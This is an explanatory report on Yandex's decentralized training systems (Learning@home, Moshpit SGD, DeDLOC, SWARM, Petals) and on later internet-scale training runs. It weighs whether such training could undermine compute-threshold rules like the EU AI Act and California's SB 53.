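# Yandex's Decentralized Training Research in the Debate over Compute Governance

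## Why does training over the internet matter to the oversight of AI?

Training over the internet means training one AI model on machines in many places that exchange their results through ordinary internet connections. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Yandex, a Russian internet company, worked with several partners on methods for training and running large neural networks this way. They wanted to make large models available to people without a supercomputer, such as university groups and volunteers with a graphics card at home.

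Governments have begun to oversee the most powerful AI systems through the chips and data centers those systems need, an approach known as compute governance. It works best if nobody can build a leading model without a very large data center. The research group Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on models trained over the internet staying far behind the leading ones. If thousands of scattered computers were enough to train a leading model, regulators would need another way to find out who was training what.

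### Training compute and its useful properties

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter requires about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out the corrections. For example, INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so even a slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

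*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. It argues that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models, and that the amount used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. A rule about large amounts of compute would therefore apply mainly to the systems that matter most. A government could also enforce such a rule, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

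Compute is detectable because of its bulk. The largest AI clusters of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas it is hard to keep people from using a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, while research talent has no good unit of measurement. Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

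Detectability has limits even for a single large site. Some data centers may sit underground or inside other industrial plants, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing. A regulator needs the operator's cooperation to learn that. Sastry and colleagues also note, in a footnote, that decentralized training across many data centers or on lower-quality chips could undermine detectability if it became more viable. They do not extend this warning to the other properties, because even a chip in someone's garage came from a manufacturer that could have declined to sell it.

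### The thresholds at issue

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses the four thresholds most central to the debate. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI and that proposed one of the four.

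| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and other duties for models with "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reporting | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
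| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^24 FLOP | A ban on training | Proposal only |

Rahman puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available parameters, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. All three would exceed the treaty's limit. The two OpenAI models also exceed the European threshold, but none of the three reaches the Californian one.

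Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed many of the Act's other deadlines but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reported. The Commission's enforcement powers over those models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

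Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, as the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Stricter rules may follow. In a September 2026 order, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification and kill switches (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on November 18. Moses also notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the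 Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Executive Order 14110, which is no longer law, set a threshold for training runs and a separate reporting rule for cloud companies with large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the reporting rule as applying to clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. Machines linked over home internet connections would never have met the networking condition, however many there were.

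The treaty proposal is the strictest of the four and the furthest from adoption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, could operate only in a monitored facility. Rahman describes this as a duty to register and monitor such clusters, which understates the restriction. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

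As the cap on clusters shows, all these rules depend on inspectors looking for machines that could perform 10^24 operations, because nobody can see that total from outside. Ansari makes a related complaint about existing rules, that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

### Why developers train in one place

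Frontier developers keep their chips together for practical reasons, not to make regulation easier. According to Rahman, chips in one cluster can exchange data at very high speed, and they can share memory, which makes a run more resilient when hardware fails. Staff can also do all the maintenance in one location. Of these advantages, fast communication is the hardest to do without.

That method is data parallelism. Each node, meaning one machine or a small group of machines, holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every batch, the nodes pool their gradients, which are lists of corrections computed from each node's data, and every copy applies the average. A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters, so each node has to send that many numbers and receive as many back after every batch.

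Epoch AI applies this to a home connection with an upload bandwidth of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), which it gives as typical for consumers. If each synchronization can take ten minutes, the connection carries 36 billion bits in that time. Half of that is used for sending and half for receiving, which leaves 18 billion bits for the gradient, or about 560 million numbers at 32 bits each. Epoch AI rounds this to a model of 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

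The second calculation estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over the internet. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. For each update, a node would have to move 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or 43 trillion bits, which would take about eight days at 60 Mb/s. Communication alone would therefore take some 5,000 years for all the updates. Extra volunteers would not shorten this time, because each would also have to send and receive a full gradient.

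Connections inside a data center are much faster. Rahman gives 400 gigabits per second as standard, and a single link at that speed would carry the same traffic in a little under ten months. A real cluster divides the traffic among thousands of links.

Both of Epoch AI's calculations assume the crudest procedure, in which every node sends every gradient uncompressed after every batch. Engineers can instead compress what the nodes send, or have them synchronize only once every several hundred batches, as in DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. They can also divide the model so that each node holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next node. One of the Yandex systems uses this technique, called pipeline parallelism. The 5,000-year figure shows how much time such methods have to save, but it does not set a limit on what is possible.

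### Distributed and decentralized training

Once a training run can span more than one site, it matters who is in charge of it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often conflate two situations, which they propose calling distributed and decentralized training. In distributed training, one central party coordinates a run across several distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across multiple data centers. In decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and no central party coordinates them. Their example of this is INTELLECT-1.

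Large companies and community projects also spread their training for different reasons. The companies do it because of electricity. The biggest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote their paper, which cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one site. The community projects want models that their members own collectively, as a counterweight to the large companies.

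A company that links five data centers is fairly easy to regulate. It can be identified and contacted, it can file the reports that SB 53 requires, and each of its sites is still large. A fully decentralized run has no obvious party responsible for reporting and nobody whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues call the second problem a loss of "shutdownability". In a peer-to-peer network, the nodes assign tasks among themselves, the rest continue when one fails, and a replacement gets what it needs from its peers. Kryś and colleagues cite several sources for these abilities, including papers by Max Ryabinin of Yandex from 2020 and 2021. They add that no training project had yet become fully decentralized, though some had made it their goal.

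Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralized training by who coordinates a run, not by the size of the sites. Rahman's paper concerns a single well-funded developer that splits its hardware into many small clusters to stay below a reporting limit. Under these definitions that is distributed training, yet it could be harder to find than a volunteer project that has to advertise for members. Epoch AI, however, uses "decentralized" for any run across separate sites, including the linked data centers of one company, so its use of the word does not imply that nobody is in charge.

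### Who did the Yandex work

Ryabinin co-wrote most of the Yandex research. The first paper, written with Anton Gusev in 2020, proposed Learning@home, a scheme for splitting a model into many specialized parts, or "experts", and placing them on different volunteers' computers. The open-source library Hivemind grew out of that project, and later systems built on it.

Two more systems followed in 2021. Moshpit SGD let unreliable nodes average their results in small, changing groups. DeDLOC, with Michael Diskin as first author, let volunteers train a model together on whatever hardware they had. Staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, took part in DeDLOC. In 2022 Alexander Borzunov and colleagues presented Petals, which is mainly for inference, that is, running a large model that somebody else has already trained. SWARM parallelism, the pipeline method, appeared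 in a January 2023 paper by Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington, Diskin and Borzunov. Several of the Yandex researchers also had posts at HSE University in Moscow.

The engineers and the policy analysts are in touch. In its article, Epoch AI thanks Ryabinin for comments and also thanks Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's treaty proposal.

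## What did the Yandex experiments show, and under what conditions?

The Yandex work began as a response to the cost of training large models. The cluster that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost over $250 million. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) pointed out that the same money would buy a hundred thousand desktops at $2,500 each, which together would have far more raw computing power. They wanted researchers to be able to borrow such machines from volunteers and train models on a scale that only large corporations could afford.

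Volunteers already lent their computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. Its jobs are independent, so a slow or broken computer doesn't delay the others. Training a single neural network is harder to divide among computers because each step depends on the results of the previous one. The early papers are therefore mostly about coordination.

### Coordinating unreliable machines

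Learning@home, the system in the 2020 paper, spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over volunteers' computers. A gating function picks a few experts to process each input. If one does not respond, the system averages the outputs of the others and continues.

Learning@home tracks which computer hosts which expert without a central server. It uses a distributed hash table, an address book that the participants store in pieces among themselves. In a network of N computers, each needs a record of only about log N others and can find any entry with about log N requests. In a test on cloud machines, finding the four best experts for an input took 0.32 seconds with 100 nodes and 0.76 seconds with 10,000.

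That test covered only the address book. To measure training speed, Ryabinin and Gusev used four graphics processors (GPUs) with artificial delays, then three rented GPUs in the eastern US, the western US and western Europe. Learning@home kept nearly its full speed with delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while ordinary model-parallel training slowed down sharply. They used handwritten digits and a small collection of Wikipedia text to check that models still learned under delay. They kept the experiments small to make them easier to reproduce, so the results show that the design tolerates delay but not that volunteers could train something like GPT-3. The more lasting product was the Hivemind library, which DeDLOC, SWARM and Petals all use.

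Most models at the time were not mixtures of experts, and their developers relied on data parallelism. The efficient way to average gradients across nodes is all-reduce, in which each node averages one slice of the gradient for the whole group. If one node drops out, all the others have to wait. If each of 512 nodes has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given round, the chance that none fails is only about 8%.

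*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) splits the nodes into small groups that change every round. For example, if nine nodes are arranged in a three-by-three grid, each row averages its numbers, then each column does, and after two rounds all nine nodes hold the exact average. A failure spoils the round for only the three nodes in that group. In general, a full grid of M^d nodes needs d rounds with groups of M. Real grids have gaps, so the average is only approximate, but it improves quickly. The paper's theorem implies that even if the nodes pair up at random, the expected squared error falls by about half each round, however many nodes there are.

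In an image-recognition test on 81 GPUs in two data centers and an office, Moshpit SGD trained about 1.3 times faster than the best earlier method of its kind. The more telling test used 66 GPUs on three continents, all in preemptible instances, which are cheap rented machines that the provider can take back at any time. They trained ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters, 1.5 times faster than a single server with eight V100s, a strong data-center GPU. The scattered GPUs had almost three times the server's theoretical computing power, so they wasted about half of it, partly because the number of active machines varied between 30 and 66. The scattered GPUs still cost less per hour than the server.

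### sahajBERT and its volunteers

DeDLOC, described in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), was the first of these systems to be tested with actual volunteers. Each device computes gradients at its own pace, and the devices average their gradients and update the model only after the whole group has processed a very large batch. This keeps communication infrequent and makes the training mathematically equivalent to large-batch training on a cluster, regardless of who is online. The system also reassigns work about twice a minute according to each device's speed and connection. For instance, a computer without a GPU can use all its bandwidth to average gradients from other devices.

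The volunteers trained a language model for Bengali, which has over 230 million native speakers but had few models. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten others took part, using 91 devices in total, many of them on free cloud services. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once, and the researchers added 16 rented GPUs. The model, sahajBERT, finished training in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as training on eight V100s. It scored 92.0% on sorting news articles by topic, compared with 90.1% for XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages that had been trained on 500 data-center GPUs. It was slightly worse at recognizing names, scoring 95.5 compared with 96.5 for XLM-R Large.

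These are good results for a model of 17 million parameters, but its small size made the task much easier. A gradient for that many parameters takes about nine seconds to upload at 60 Mb/s, the home connection speed that Epoch AI assumes. sahajBERT has so few parameters because it uses the ALBERT design, in which all layers share one set. Diskin and colleagues chose that design partly because it needs little communication.

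The project also had identifiable organizers, who used a list of approved participants to keep out malicious ones. DeDLOC needs at least one "backbone" machine online at all times to admit new participants and store copies of the model.

### How SWARM divides a model

Moshpit SGD and DeDLOC both require every node to hold the whole model, so the smallest GPU limits the model's size. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by using pipeline parallelism. In a 48-layer model split into three stages, for example, the first node runs layers 1 to 16 and sends its output, a set of numbers called activations, to the second node. The second node runs layers 17 to 32 and sends its own output to the last node. Corrections then travel back along the same route, and each node works out the gradients for its own layers.

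An ordinary pipeline is a fixed chain. Its slowest node holds up the others, and a single failure stops the run. SWARM instead has a pool of interchangeable nodes at each stage, and training goes like this:

1. A small program called a trainer looks up which nodes currently serve the first stage. It sends a small batch of data to the one with the least accumulated processing time, so a node that is twice as fast receives twice as many batches.
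2. The trainer routes the output through the second and third stages in the same way. If a node fails to respond, the trainer sends the work to another node in that stage and avoids the failed one until it announces itself again.
3. The corrections travel back, and the nodes add up their gradients. Once they have jointly processed a full batch, the nodes within each stage average their gradients and update their layers.
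4. Every five minutes, the nodes compare the queues at the different stages. If one stage is overloaded, a node from the least busy stage moves there and downloads the current parameters from its new neighbors.

The run can continue as long as every stage has at least one working node and at least one trainer is running. To test the rebalancing in step 4, Ryabinin and colleagues simulated a pipeline using a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving. The pipeline reached 96% of the best possible throughput with rebalancing and 83% without it. The gap grew with time, and in the last hour the pipeline reached 89% with rebalancing and 45% without it. Researchers still use the system, and *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for checking the work of untrusted nodes, has been adapted to it.

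### The square-cube law

SWARM claims that larger models can be easier to train over slow connections. The argument starts with a simplified pipeline in which each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends on the result. The result has n² entries, and each takes about n multiplications, so the work grows as n³ while the data sent grows only as n². If n doubles, each stage has eight times as much computing to do but only four times as much data to send. The paper calls this the square-cube law.

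The same conclusion holds for a Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, though the exponents are lower. Each token passes between layers as a list of H numbers, where H is the width of the model. Most of the work inside a layer is multiplying that list by matrices with sides proportional to H, which takes about H² operations. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic between layers and quadruples the arithmetic within them.

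Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with layers ranging in size from those of BERT-base, a small 2018 language model, to those of GPT-3. Each server held one layer and processed 512 tokens at a time over a 500 Mb/s connection.

| One layer, 512 tokens | BERT-base | GPT-3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 12,288 | 16 times |
| Numbers sent in each direction | 393,000 | 6.3 million | 16 times |
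| Arithmetic (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^12 | 250 times |
| Time the GPU was busy | 18% | 82% | |
| The same with 100 ms of latency | 3% | 60% | |

The amount of arithmetic rose by a factor of almost exactly 256, the square of 16. A 100-millisecond delay, roughly the delay between continents, reduced the large layers' useful time by about a quarter but left the small ones almost idle. The servers were all in one data center, so the experiment simulated a slow network but not the internet's other problems. The percentages measure only how long a GPU was working, not how close it came to its top speed.

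The law covers only the traffic between stages. Nodes within a stage must also average their gradients, and the number of parameters per layer also grows with the square of the width, from 7 million to 1.8 billion in this comparison. In another test, with four layers spread over 16 machines at 500 Mb/s, averaging took 7.4 minutes for GPT-3-sized layers and less than a minute for layers a third as wide. Large batches help because the nodes average less often. For their main run, the researchers also used a model with far fewer gradients to average.

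### The main run and its training compute

That model has 1.01 billion parameters, but each of its three stages applies the same layer 16 times, so it needs as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters. The team trained it for about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4s, which are low-power GPUs, and compressed the data sent between nodes to 8 bits per number. For comparison, they trained the same model with standard data parallelism on 128 A100s, which are much faster GPUs. The two learning curves were similar, which is good evidence that SWARM's improvised routing does not harm learning.

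How large was this run by the standards of compute governance? The following is a rough estimate from the paper's figures, not a number that its authors published. In a speed test, the T4s processed 17.6 samples per second. At 2,048 tokens per sample, that is about 36,000 tokens per second. Each token takes about 6 × 13 billion FLOP, and four weeks have 2.4 million seconds:

17.6 × 2,048 × (6 × 13 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

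The true figure is probably lower than 7 × 10^21 FLOP, because the samples were shorter early in the run, starting at 256 tokens, and the number of machines fluctuated. In a separate test, the team reported that it could reliably keep at most 128 preemptible machines for a long time. Even 7 × 10^21 FLOP is only about 1/1,400 of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and roughly a ninth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

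### What SWARM needed to work well

One team rented all the machines for the main run. The machines could go offline at any moment, but they communicated over a cloud provider's network, and none belonged to strangers who might cheat or lose interest. The run is therefore better evidence about training on cheap rented hardware than about training on volunteers' home computers.

Sharing layers also made a large difference. With sharing, the T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had on an infinitely fast network. With ordinary layers, which have many more gradients to average, they reached 46%. A set of 56 A100s reached 66% with sharing and 32% without. Slow connections waste more of a faster GPU's capacity because it processes its data sooner and spends more of its time waiting for the network.

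The paper is less clear about how much bandwidth the system needs. According to its abstract, the team trained the model with "less than 200Mb/s" of network bandwidth. In the detailed measurements, keeping the T4s fully busy took 318 Mb/s of upload and 398 Mb/s of download, even with shared layers and compression. Averaging gradients and other tasks added roughly 100 Mb/s to the total. These measurements are hard to reconcile with the abstract, but they are safer to rely on. The measured upload speed alone is more than five times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home connection.

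Ryabinin and colleagues write that in a supercomputer, SWARM is by default "worse than traditional parallelism" because of its extra complexity, and they advise against using it for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Its advantage is price. In a smaller experiment, they trained ALBERT to the same quality on eight reliable V100s for $1,374 and on 32 preemptible T4s for $498, and the T4s finished sooner. They hoped this would help researchers who work on less common languages, among others.

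### Petals runs models that already exist

By 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, but few people could run it, because it needs about 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) spreads the model over many people's GPUs, with each server holding a few consecutive layers. The user's computer finds a fast chain of servers that together cover the whole model, and sends each token through it. The computer also keeps a copy of what it sent to each server, so that a replacement can pick up where a failed server stopped.

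On 14 real servers in Europe and North America, with a mix of GPUs, Petals ran BLOOM at 0.83 steps per second, or a little under one token per second. Someone with a single GPU would usually use offloading instead, which keeps the model in ordinary memory and loads it into the GPU piece by piece. Offloading could reach 0.18 steps per second at best. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2, a newer model with 70 billion parameters, ran at 2.29 steps per second on three T4 GPUs and at 1.57 with 100 milliseconds of latency, compared with 0.14 using offloading.

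Bandwidth hardly affected these speeds. When the researchers cut the connection between three servers running BLOOM from 1,000 to 100 Mb/s, the speed fell only from 1.71 to 1.66 steps per second. A single token's activations are only a few kilobytes, so the main slowdown is the delay each time they pass to another server. Privacy is a bigger drawback, since whoever runs the first layers can reconstruct the user's text. A dishonest server could also return false results.

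Petals can also fine-tune a model, or adapt it to a particular task. The user's computer stores and updates a small set of additional parameters. According to the 2022 paper, the servers leave BLOOM's 176 billion parameters unchanged, so nobody has to average gradients for them.

For this reason, Petals is not evidence that anyone could pretrain such a model (train it from scratch) over the internet. Pretraining changes every parameter many thousands of times and requires far more arithmetic. The 14 servers handled 179 tokens per second when they processed text in large batches, which is much more efficient than producing one token at a time. If the estimate above is right, the SWARM run processed up to 87 billion tokens. The Petals servers would need about 15 years to run that many tokens through BLOOM once, without training the model.

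## How far does Epoch AI think training over the internet can scale?

By the end of 2025, several companies had trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. In a review that Epoch AI published that December, Jaime Sevilla drew on more than 100 papers and concluded that a training run as large as those behind the leading models is probably technically feasible over the internet, but that nobody is likely to gather enough machines for one this decade.

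### What the review takes from Yandex

Training over the internet has to work with slow connections, machines that differ and drop out, and participants who may not be trustworthy. Sevilla expects engineers to overcome the problems of unreliable machines and trust, and cites SWARM as evidence that a mixed, changing network is manageable. Sevilla is more worried about slow connections. The review cites SWARM's square-cube law as a reason why pipeline parallelism suits slow links better when the model is large, and mentions Learning@home as a way to distribute a mixture-of-experts model.

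These points are about design. Sevilla bases the estimate of how large a run could be on a later run, INTELLECT-1, and on other groups' methods, most of which use data parallelism.

### Low-communication training

DiLoCo, the method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, lets nodes work alone for many batches before they average their results:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters.
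2. Each node trains its own copy on its own data for H batches, which are called inner steps.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the nodes average these differences.
4. Every node applies the average to the old parameters as if it were a gradient, and the next round begins.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θₘ for those that node m ends up with, the average over M nodes is:

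Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Step 4 also uses momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates and gives much better models than plain averaging. Since the nodes communicate only once every H batches, their traffic falls by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues found that H could be as high as 500 with a small loss of quality. That alone would reduce Epoch AI's figure for training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections from 5,000 years to ten.

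Two kinds of compression reduce the traffic further. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits and Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, used 4, which reduces traffic by a factor of four to eight compared with 32 bits (Sevilla gives two to four). Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. The node adds the rest to its next update, so that information is delayed but not lost. Streaming DiLoCo also sends the model in pieces while training continues, so nodes spend less time waiting.

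DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more nodes take part. Citing experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025), Sevilla estimates that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute as one node to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for 10,000 nodes, or about 8^4.4, is:

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Sevilla calls this estimate naive, and it does extrapolate from a measurement on eight nodes to a network over a thousand times larger. Even so, a sixfold penalty is small compared with the shortage of machines.

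Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across many machines. Most of the work is generating attempts, and nodes can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes this way, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. But INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters, so it did not show that such a network could train one from scratch.

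### Extrapolating from INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 used fairly simple methods, DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit quantization. Its nodes trained independently for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 7. Sevilla estimates that with better compression, the same connections could support a model eight times larger. Using 4 bits would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would reduce it by another factor of four.

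According to the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size. The larger model would therefore have 80 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (80 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 64 times the compute of INTELLECT-1. It is above the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty and more than a third of the EU's threshold.

Sevilla adds that sending updates during the 38 minutes of work could allow a model twice as large again, with four times the compute. Multiplying the two steps would overstate the total, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla explains in a footnote that a larger model needs a larger cluster to finish in the same time. The larger cluster finishes its 100 batches sooner, which leaves less time to send data in the background. Applying the footnote's formula to all the techniques together gives a model about 9 times larger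 than INTELLECT-1 and roughly 80 times the compute, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A longer run or more inner steps would raise the limit.

All these methods reduce quality a little, and nobody had tested them together at this scale. Somewhat reassuringly, Sevilla estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained conventionally around the same time with a similar amount of compute.

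Companies with their own cables do not face these limits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 data centers, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times as much as a 60 Mb/s home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Distance is not much of an obstacle for a rich company, but Epoch AI expects most such companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can find enough power.

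### Could anyone gather enough machines?

By late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Sevilla estimates that this is about 1,000 times less than the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

The gap had been closing quickly. Since 2020 the largest internet run had grown by a factor of 600,000, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training had recently grown about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close after:

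log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5 years

Sevilla estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which fits a gap closer to 2,000-fold. On that estimate, internet training would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031. The trends alone therefore only weakly support the conclusion that it will not catch up this decade. That conclusion depends on growth slowing down.

The fivefold figure for the frontier still looks reasonable. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing 3 times a year. These spending figures cover whole companies rather than single training runs, but each dollar also buys more computing as chips improve.

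Sevilla estimates how long the internet projects could keep growing by looking at how many machines have joined other networks. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data center held less than 2% of them. Many of the others may be idle at times, but a volunteer project could reach only a fraction of them. Folding@home, a protein-folding project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

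An estimate based on Bitcoin is much higher. Its network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data center capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train neural networks, so the comparison shows only how much equipment a network can attract when it pays its participants, whereas Folding@home relied on volunteers.

Sevilla concludes from these cases that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The lower end looks generous because Templar, the largest active network Sevilla found, already ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and a network the size of Folding@home would be less than three times as fast.

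Sevilla also writes that the current rate of growth, 20 times a year, could last three to six years. At that rate, however, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. The same increases would take roughly three to six years at 4 times a year, the rate at which the gap was closing. If Sevilla's limits are about right, growth should slow sooner than the article's estimate, which makes its main conclusion more convincing.

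### Covenant-72B and the trend in 2026

When Sevilla wrote the review, Templar was already training a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in March and described the run as the largest of its kind, which it still appears to be. Templar trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1.

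Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes, or 30 batches, between exchanges. The compression method, SparseLoCo, divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. It uses 2 bits for each number and 12 for its position, which shrinks a block by a factor of 146, from 131,072 bits to 896. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time training, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

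Lidin and colleagues give these times for connections that download at up to 500 Mb/s and upload at up to 110 Mb/s. The times are hard to reconcile with those speeds. Even after compression, an update to 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s, and each participant also had to download the others' updates. The speed limits may apply separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

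The chips were Nvidia B200s, among the most powerful data-center chips, and each participant needed at least eight, so the network was made up of small clusters. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Anyone with the hardware could join without approval and earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. A program called a validator checked whether each update improved the model and chose which ones to use. Participants exchanged updates through storage hosted by Cloudflare, so the run still relied on a large company's servers.

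The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text. The model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that differences in the training data make the comparison imprecise. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so even the best internet-trained model was years behind the most advanced models.

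Covenant-72B also suggests that growth has slowed. Twentyfold growth from Sevilla's range would have produced a run of between 1.2 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, but Covenant-72B falls within the old range. The 20-times trend began from a very low base. Dividing 6 × 10^23 by 600,000 gives 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under an hour. SWARM's main run, at up to 7 × 10^21 FLOP, is a much higher starting point. Between its publication in January 2023 and that of Covenant-72B, compute grew about 70-fold, or a little under 4 times a year, which is slower than Sevilla's figure for the frontier. The comparison is rough because SWARM's rented machines communicated over a cloud provider's network and its total compute is uncertain.

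A larger open project that started in August 2026 used data-center hardware rather than training over the internet. Marin, which began at Stanford, planned to train a model with 535 billion parameters in about three months, using 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). It runs on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems and shares its code, data and training records as it goes.

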